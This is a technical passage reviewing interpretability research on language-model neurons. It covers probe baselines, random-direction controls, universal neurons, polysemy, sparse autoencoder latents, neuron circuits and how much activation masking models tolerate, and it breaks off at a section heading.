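A probe's accuracy depends on which examples the researchers compare. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random tokens with an F1 score above 0.95. Yet titles made up less than half of its activations, because it also responded to section headings. The score was still high because section headings are rare among random tokens.

A neuron can seem specific to one feature in a balanced test even if half of its activations in ordinary text occur without that feature. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 10,000, and a neuron activates every time it appears but also on one in 10,000 of the remaining tokens. In a test with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.5, so the neuron would look perfect or nearly perfect. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it would activate on about 100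 tokens with the feature and 100 without it.

### The random-direction control

People are good at finding patterns, so a theme that seems to run through a list of passages may be weak evidence of what a neuron represents. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by comparing neurons with random directions. For each neuron or direction, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or ten random sentences.

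| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns also changed with the dataset. In text from Quora, one neuron's top examples were questions about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia, they were sentences about historical events with dates; and in novels, they were descriptions of people taking things out of bags and pockets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

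Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction leads to different sentences in each. However, some directions had a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words they tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

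This is a strong argument against trusting top examples from one dataset, but weaker evidence that feed-forward neurons aren't meaningful. The study's "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output for a special token that represents the whole sentence. Like the residual stream, this output has no privileged basis, so we have little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions.

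Gurnee and colleagues ran a comparable control on neurons inside the feed-forward block. They trained probes for the compound words on single neurons and on random mixtures of the layer's neurons, then compared the best 50 of each. The single neurons predicted the compounds better. This suggests the neuron basis is meaningful even in layers where most of the neurons they examined were polysemantic.

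### Neurons that reappear after retraining

Retraining a model from different random weights also tests whether the neuron basis is arbitrary. If it were, a neuron in one model would match individual neurons in another no better than it matched random mixtures of them.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens and looked for its best match in each of the other models. From the correlation with the best-matching neuron, they subtracted the correlation with the best-matching random mixture:

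excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures

They averaged this over the four other models and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, some to medical text, some to certain positions in a text, and one to tokens that follow a comma. If the neuron basis were arbitrary, separately trained models would be very unlikely to have individual neurons for the same features. This is evidence that the basis is not arbitrary, but only for the few percent of neurons that are universal.

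The other neurons may respond to similar features in different combinations in each model, which would fit either superposition or accidental sharing, or they may do nothing useful. The result doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and the percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that 11.3% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They counted matches with one other model at a time, using 5 million tokens.

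Universal neurons activate less often than others in the same layer. Their inputs to the activation function are usually negative but occasionally very high, as we would expect from detectors for specific features. These neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are important. At least some rarely active neurons therefore seem to be detectors that different models learn independently.

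Nandan and colleagues also followed these neurons during training. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% three quarters of the way through. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next, so most matches are unlikely to be temporary accidents.

They report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than removing all the others did. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons could be removed with little effect. That much redundancy would be extraordinary, so the result needs confirmation before it counts as evidence that the other neurons are spare.

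### Two concepts or one word?

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the apparent overlap between concepts comes from shared words such as "bank". They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings and compared feed-forward activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money in both | "bank" for money and for a river |
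| Different words | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word with two meanings produced more similar activations than synonyms did. If neurons mainly represented meaning, we would expect the reverse. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity (which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction) was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

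To compare models, the researchers divided this gap by the full range of similarity:

R = (same word, different meaning − different words, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different words, different meaning)

A positive R means that sharing a word contributes more to the similarity than sharing a meaning.

| Model | R for the starting token vectors | R in the first layer | Lowest R in any reported layer |
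|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

R is already high in the token vectors that enter the model. In GPT-2, it falls below that starting value from the second layer on. The layers therefore seem to receive much of the overlap from the word and gradually reduce it. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers their similarity and raises R.

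Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word form. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected GPT-2's polysemanticity scores for neurons that detect word forms, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in a middle layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, were no longer flagged as polysemantic. They consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

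The correction needs text with labelled meanings, so researchers can't yet apply it to ordinary text. Shared words probably inflate the count of polysemantic neurons, but they don't explain the clearest examples, which respond to phrases with no word in common, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven".

### Different concepts at different strengths

A neuron that responds to several concepts may still distinguish them if each produces a different level of activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using texts sorted into classes such as news topics and emotions. For each class, a neuron's activations roughly followed a normal distribution. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the distributions for different classes had different averages and overlapped only partly.

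The researchers then tried to make the models fail on one class without affecting the others. They set units to zero either always or only when the activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the target class.

| Model and dataset | What they set to zero | Accuracy lost on the target class | Accuracy lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | Whole units | 81.0 points | 15.4 points |
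| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | Only the target range | 78.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama, news topics | Whole units | 93.4 points | 66.0 points |
| Llama, news topics | Only the target range | 93.5 points | 48.4 points |

The range-based method did less damage to the other classes, so the level of activation carries information about the class. But the ranges overlap heavily in Llama, where the other classes still lost almost half their accuracy. The method works only if the two classes' activations, treated as normal distributions, are far apart. If the distributions have the same spread and their averages differ by one standard deviation, the target range still contains 93% of the other class's activations. At three standard deviations, it contains 31%.

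The study by Haider and colleagues can't show how common polysemantic neurons are, because it counts a unit as polysemantic if it is among the top 30% for more than one class. With 14 classes, as in the encyclopedia dataset, the average unit is in the top 30% for 4.2 of them, whatever the units represent. The units are also coordinates of each layer's output rather than feed-forward neurons, and their activations are bell-shaped, unlike those of a neuron that is silent on most text.

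It's unclear whether later layers could use separate activation ranges, even in a feed-forward block. A medium activation adds a vector in the same direction as a strong one, only shorter. A single ReLU neuron in a later layer can't respond to the shorter vector and ignore the longer one, because its activation never falls as its input rises, although several neurons together could. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for gated neurons fit a simpler arrangement of one main feature and many weaker ones.

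### Why rarely active neurons are the hardest to label

A neuron that activates strongly on one token in 10 million would do so about twice in a sample of 20 million tokens. A list of its top 20 examples would contain those two and 18 others where the activation is close to the neuron's usual low level. Someone reading the list might conclude that the neuron is polysemantic or has no meaning.

Leaving out the weak examples doesn't solve the problem. If both strong examples mention the same chemical in a patent, the neuron might detect that chemical, a wider group of chemicals, or a phrase common in patents. More examples would distinguish these possibilities, but finding 20 would take about 200 million tokens, and several might still come from the same document.

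Rare responses are also easy to miss in neurons that activate more often. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two features, one of which is 1,000 times as common as the other. A list of 20 examples has only about a 2% chance of including the rarer feature. A reader would need about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the rarer feature produces the stronger response, it can fill most of the list of top examples as the sample grows. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with the neuron that responds to "prime factors". In 300 million tokens, they had found it responding to many unrelated phrases. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as the word for beauty. Someone who saw only the second list would take the neuron for a detector of one German word and miss all its weaker responses.

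Examples from every level of activation and from several datasets would reveal more of these responses. Gurnee and colleagues also recommend looking for top examples in text where the neuron should be silent, such as English text for a French neuron. But these searches work only if the researcher includes the right kind of text, which is hard when the neuron's function is unknown.

Researchers can see which tokens a neuron would make more or less likely by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions. This requires no activating examples, so it works even for a neuron that was silent on the whole sample. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find neurons in GPT-2 that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, including one that makes years between 1700 and 2050 less likely. However, the method captures only a neuron's direct effect on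 the prediction, and it works best for neurons in late layers. Dead and rarely active neurons are most common in early layers, where much of a neuron's effect depends on how later layers use its output.

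## Comparing neurons with directions found by sparse autoencoders

A neuron that is hard to interpret alone may still be part of an interpretable combination. In the Pythia models, for example, no single neuron represented "social security", but the sum of three neurons did. Sparse autoencoders search a whole layer for such combinations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to the neurons of a feed-forward layer. Call the layer's activations at one token a. An encoder turns a into the values of a large set of units called latents:

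zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (a − b) + cⱼ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per latent:

â = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder weights eⱼ, the directions vⱼ and the constants b and cⱼ to minimise the average of

|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Every direction vⱼ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions.

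Suppose the phrase "social security" activates three neurons at 2 each. With one latent per neuron, the autoencoder incurs a penalty of 6λ to reconstruct (2, 2, 2). A single latent that points equally along all three neurons can reconstruct the same activations with a value of 3.46, for a penalty of 3.46λ. The penalty therefore favors a single latent for the phrase.

Researchers argue for superposition by comparing the number of neurons in a layer with the number of features an autoencoder finds there. If a layer has 512 neurons and an autoencoder finds thousands of directions, each for a different feature that the model uses, then features outnumber neurons and have to share them. The argument depends on the directions being real features of the model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses autoencoders to measure superposition, assumes that autoencoders should recover the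 features if networks use superposition. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the directions an autoencoder finds were in superposition. Researchers also choose the number of directions before training the autoencoder, so a large number doesn't by itself show that the model has that many features.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 latents

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

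One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. Scores ran from 0 to 14, and the examples covered the whole range of activations, not only the highest. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a 0 means the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

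One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, and 98% of those with an activation above 5. No single neuron is equivalent to this latent. The neuron whose activations best match it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's predictions, so this is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

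The Arabic latent also helps with a problem that Bricken and colleagues found in another experiment. They trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single on/off neuron illustrates why. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by their own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. The loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, although the model can no longer distinguish A from B.

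This partly answers a question that the toy models left open, because it shows that the loss used to train language models can favor shared neurons. It also means that a polysemantic neuron may combine features that the model never separates. An autoencoder can rule this out in particular cases, because its only input is the layer's activations, so it can't separate two features unless the layer does. Since the autoencoder has a latent for Arabic alone, the layer as a whole distinguishes languages that one of its neurons mixes.

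### More latents than features?

Of the 4,096 latents, 460 were almost or entirely silent. The other 3,636 come to about seven per neuron. If most of them were separate features, the layer would clearly be in superposition.

The number of latents for a given topic depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did. An even larger autoencoder had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and accept that there may be no correct number of features to find.

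The sparsity penalty can even produce extra latents when there is no superposition at all. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 in physics texts and another has an activation of 1 on the word "the". Both are monosemantic. On "the" in a physics text, the activations are (1, 1), and latents along the two neuron axes pay a penalty of 2λ to rebuild them. A latent along the diagonal pays only 1.41λ. The encoder can reserve that latent for the combination and silence the other two:

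z₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

z₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

z₃ = 1.41 × ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The autoencoder now has three readable latents for a layer that stores two features in two neurons. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may cause this, but they suspect that the model itself also treats "the" in physics as a separate feature, because this lets it predict more sharply than adding the effects of "the" and "physics" would.

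Their smallest autoencoder had only as many latents as the layer has neurons, and it also found clear latents, including ones for base64 and German. We would expect this if the features were merely rotated relative to the neurons, as in distributed coding without superposition. A replication by the researcher Neel Nanda, published with the paper, is consistent with features being either in superposition or merely rotated. He studied a different one-layer model, in which one neuron was enough to explain the directions of 4% of the latents, two to ten neurons were enough for another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread over more neurons.

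### Controls with random weights and random directions

Readable latents could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, which makes sense because even a scrambled model preserves information about which token it has read. The researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for the others, so they concluded that training had added structure. Automated scores don't seem to be enough to tell trained models from randomized ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

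Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three controls on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B:

- In one control, the directions vⱼ stayed at their random starting values.
- In another, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above.
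- In the last, the encoder weights eⱼ stayed random, and training set only the thresholds and the decoder.

The headline scores were close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a latent's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
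| Success at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These controls show that a readable latent is weak evidence of a real feature, as does the finding that people found random directions as readable as BERT's units. The test for detecting concepts is especially easy to pass because the autoencoders had 73,728 latents, so some will match almost any concept by chance.

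But the control that scored 0.79 is less random than it sounds, because training could change its directions a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. With completely frozen directions, the autoencoder reproduced only 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 at changing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained version. It matched the trained version only at detecting concepts. Learning the directions therefore helps, though less than the usual scores suggest.

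#### Known features that autoencoders miss

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one recovering three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 99.9%.

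In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

Even 7% of 3,200 is 224 features, more than twice the number of dimensions, so inferring superposition from those latents would have been correct. In a real model, though, nobody knows which latents are correct. The failure on rare features matters more for dormant neurons, because if a neuron detects something rare, these autoencoders would be likely to miss it.

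### Do latents separate concepts better?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder latents with the coordinates of a model's hidden state, using texts and words labelled by class. For each class, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured the share that appeared on every class's list. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the share was around 38% for the model's coordinates and 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents.

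A unit can make this list for every class without representing any of them. For example, a coordinate with a large constant value would count as shared by all classes. The researchers therefore also calculated a separability score, which compares the distributions of a unit's activations for k classes:

S = √((H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution for class i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if all classes produce the same activations and 1 if their activations never overlap. A unit that is always on for one class and on half the time for another scores 0.56.

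| Classes | Model's own coordinates | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents are clearly more selective than the neurons, but many still respond to several classes. Part of their advantage may come from latents that are rarely active. A unit scores 1 if all its activations belong to one class, so a latent that is active on a single example gets a perfect score.

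The researchers also tried to remove one class from the models while keeping the others. Zeroing whole latents was more selective than zeroing whole coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Latents did better in 38 of 40 with a method that suppresses activations according to how likely they are to come from the target class, so individual latents carry more separable information than individual coordinates.

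The hidden state has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are a weak baseline for evaluating latents, and neurons inside the feed-forward block are a stronger one.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents and found that neurons could do as well. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behavior, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

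Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

To measure completeness, they instead ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the units intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. They used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples per type to choose the units and 40 new pairs to test them.

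#### Measuring before the output projection

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output as its neurons. A single active neuron typically changes almost every coordinate of that output, so a circuit needs many coordinates to capture one neuron's effect.

Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' activations before multiplication by the output matrix D. This alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed most of the gap between neurons and latents.

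#### A better way to score neurons

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. A simple estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of m, but this is inaccurate when the network isn't linear. At an input of about −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28 but has a slope of zero, so the estimate for that input would be zero.

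The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two values of the activation. It needs a separate backward pass for each step, and the results are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats certain parts of the computation as constants, including the attention pattern and the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in SiLU, so the network behaves linearly around the current input. For the SiLU example, the estimate becomes −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the correct output.

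RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values, as in a gated neuron. If the gate is 2 and the other factor is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, which is twice the product. With halved gradients, each factor gets 3, and the total equals the product.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and latents no longer had an advantage. One neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two. The researchers also report supporting results from Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

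#### What a narrow task can show

A small circuit can consist of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects, Korean text and the names of chemicals. The test sentences contain no Korean or chemical names, so the neuron appears to detect only plural subjects, and two hundred neurons like it could form a perfect circuit for this task.

The result counts against one form of distributed coding. If the model spread information about the subject's grammatical number evenly over 10,000 neurons, the best 200 would carry only about 2% of it. This feature is evidently more concentrated in Llama. Nanda found that most latents are spread over many neurons, but that may be because his model had one layer and no gates. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated blocks may let a model fit in more features while keeping its activations sparse.

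They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. However, some neurons respond to more than their group's name suggests. The "Dallas" group included a neuron described as responding primarily to Houston, and the "say Austin" group included one for words ending in "un".

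### Do the same neurons recur?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined neuron circuits in five models on six more varied tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. It defined a task's circuit as the neurons that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score on at least half of 1,000 examples.

The circuits were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. But the same neurons rarely recurred from one example to the next. The typical circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example, or roughly 1,000 out of 23,000 to 35,000. Latents in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. This supports the finding of Arora and colleagues that latents have no clear advantage as units for circuits.

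Six tasks are too few to test properly whether neurons serve many features each. If they did, we might expect removing one task's circuit to do more damage to the other tasks, but a neuron that serves 100 of a million features will seldom matter for two tasks out of six.

Recurrence may be low because different sums rely on different neurons, as they would if many neurons were narrow detectors. The scores may also be noisy, or several neurons may be able to do the same work. A comparison of attribution methods gives some support to these last two explanations. When integrated gradients and RelP were applied to the same task, only 16% of the neurons in either circuit appeared in both. Under this definition, a neuron that is essential for only one example in 50 never enters a task's circuit, so rarely active neurons are likely to be left out.

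### Overlaps that several models share

If features share neurons by chance, separately trained models should combine different features. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) argues that some combinations recur. Using autoencoders for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, the paper found 459,229 pairs of latents with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions, where each pair had a close counterpart in the other model. Pushing a model's activations along one latent's direction made tokens associated with the other latent more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap.

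To test whether larger models share these overlaps, the researchers started prompts with text that activates one latent of a pair and recorded how often tokens associated with the other latent entered the model's top 30 predictions.

| Target and model | Text for the target itself | Text for an overlapping latent | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Places, Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
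| Numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Science, Gemma 2 9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 20.2% |

The advantage over random text is mostly small. For numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, latents with less overlap reached 32.9%, slightly better than those with more. The count of shared pairs also needs a baseline, because an autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs and some would recur by chance.

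The pairs may be less unrelated than their descriptions suggest. Language models rated 27.7% of them as plausibly connected. Given an overlapping pair and a pair with equally dissimilar descriptions but less overlap, a model chose the overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time. Bricken and colleagues suggest that overlaps might recur because latents with similar effects on the next token tend to have similar directions. These results are some evidence that features aren't arranged purely at random. They don't rule out accidental sharing for most neurons, especially since overlapping directions are not the same as features that share a particular neuron.

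Gong and colleagues also silenced and amplified individual neurons, some of which had strong connections to more than 500 groups of latents. Silencing these highly connected neurons changed the output less than silencing neurons with fewer connections did, but amplifying them had a very large effect. A small effect from removal therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is unconnected to the model's features. Amplification can create activations that never occur in normal use, so its large effect doesn't show that the model relies on these neurons.

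### Dead latents say nothing about dead neurons

Autoencoders also have dead units. In the main autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once per million. Dead latents are artefacts of fitting the autoencoder, since their number changes with the learning rate, batch size, optimizer and length of training even when the language model stays the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that 0.1% of latents were dead in fully trained autoencoders, compared with 0.5% when the directions were frozen and 1% when the encoder was frozen. The language model doesn't use the autoencoder, so a dead latent isn't redundant capacity in the model, and the number of dead latents isn't evidence about dead neurons.

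Autoencoders also reveal little about quiet neurons in the model. A neuron that is always at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder needs no latent to represent it. Ignoring a neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in 100,000 adds only 0.00025 to the average squared error. Ignoring a feature with an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens adds 0.01, 40 times as much. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents will use them for the common feature first.

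### Explanations that remain tied

The Arabic latent shows that polysemantic neurons can blur features that the model is able to tell apart. The verb circuits in Llama make it unlikely that the model spreads every feature over most of its neurons. Superposition, accidental sharing and a moderately distributed code fall between these extremes, and all three predict the readable directions that researchers have found, which combine several neurons that each respond to other things too.

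A feature count could identify superposition specifically, but only if it counts just the features that the layer keeps distinct and later layers use, and counts each one once even when the autoencoder has split it into several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that the network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good description, so a clear description can't replace testing what each direction does.

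It is still unclear whether dormant neurons are redundant or detect rare inputs. Sparse autoencoders tend to miss both kinds of neuron, as do circuits built from the neurons that recur across examples.

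## Removing quiet neurons in bulk

If quiet neurons are redundant, removing many of them at once should do little harm. Researchers have tested this by masking and by pruning. Masking zeroes the neurons that are quiet at the current token, so the set changes from token to token, while pruning deletes the same neurons for every input. A model that tolerates heavy masking may therefore still need every one of its neurons.

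### Why masking 70% doesn't mean 70% are spare

Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each token needs three of them:

| Token | Neurons needed | Neurons masked |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1, 2, 3 | 4–10 |
| "acid" | 4, 5, 6 | 1–3, 7–10 |
| "dissolves" | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6, 10 |
| "zinc" | 1, 2, 10 | 3–9 |

Masking can drop a different 70% of the neurons at each token without harm, but the layer needs all ten neurons to process the four tokens. If we pruned 70% and kept only neurons 1, 2 and 3, the layer would still work for "The". It would have only two of the three neurons it needs for "zinc", and none of those it needs for "acid" and "dissolves".

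Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, examined how much the masks change in real models. They masked the smallest inputs to every weight matrix, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, and measured the share of inputs that stayed active at every token. This share fell roughly exponentially as the text got longer. Even when they masked only 10% of inputs at each token, they found it hard to identify inputs that were always active.

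Pruning depends on the share of neurons that stay masked at every token. If masks covered a random 70% of a layer at each token, only 0.08% of the neurons would stay masked for 20 tokens in a row. The real share is higher because some neurons are silent on almost all text, but it can't be calculated from the percentage masked at each token.

Masking also does less damage than pruning to detectors for rare inputs. When the chemical appears, the hypothetical chemical detector's activation is among the largest in the layer, so masking leaves it in place. Pruning by average activation would delete the detector permanently. A model can therefore perform well under masking even if its quiet neurons detect rare inputs.

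### How much masking models tolerate

In September 2025, Szatkowski and colleagues measured the effect of masking neurons in 13 open models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their top-p rule keeps the largest activations that together make up a share p of a layer's total activation, and sets the rest to zero. They applied the same p to every layer, tried a range of values, and recorded how many neurons each value masked and how accurately the model answered nine sets of test questions. A model's critical sparsity is the highest share of neurons they could mask while keeping at least 99% of its original accuracy.

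| Model | Critical sparsity | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
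| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama but fluctuates in Qwen, perhaps because the depth and width of the Qwen models don't increase together.

Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that larger models have "an increasingly pronounced long tail of neurons" that contribute little. But the neurons in this tail can differ from token to token, and larger layers still use more neurons in total. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, the number of neurons per layer rises from 6,912 to 21,504, and the average number left active at critical sparsity rises from about 3,400 to about 5,600.

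The result also depends on how researchers decide which neurons are quiet. When Szatkowski and colleagues masked the smallest gate values instead of the smallest activations, critical sparsity fell to 53.0% in Gemma 3 27B and 22.8% in Gemma 3 1B. A masked neuron adds nothing under either rule, so the difference comes from which neurons each rule selects. The rules can select different neurons because a small gate value doesn't guarantee a small activation.

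Szatkowski and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of a layer's activations, which bears more directly on redundancy because it estimates how many independent directions the activations vary along. As a share of the layer's width, effective rank fell with model size, which suggests that in larger models more neurons are close to linear combinations of others. However, the calculation used batches of text from a single test. If a batch has fewer tokens than the layer has neurons, the number of tokens limits the rank. A wider layer would then have a lower rank relative to its width even if its neurons were no more redundant.

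Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a whole passage over several steps, it ranged from 50.8% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, to 83.3% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Models generally tolerated more masking on tasks they were good at, though the relationship was loose.

### Part of the damage is a missing constant

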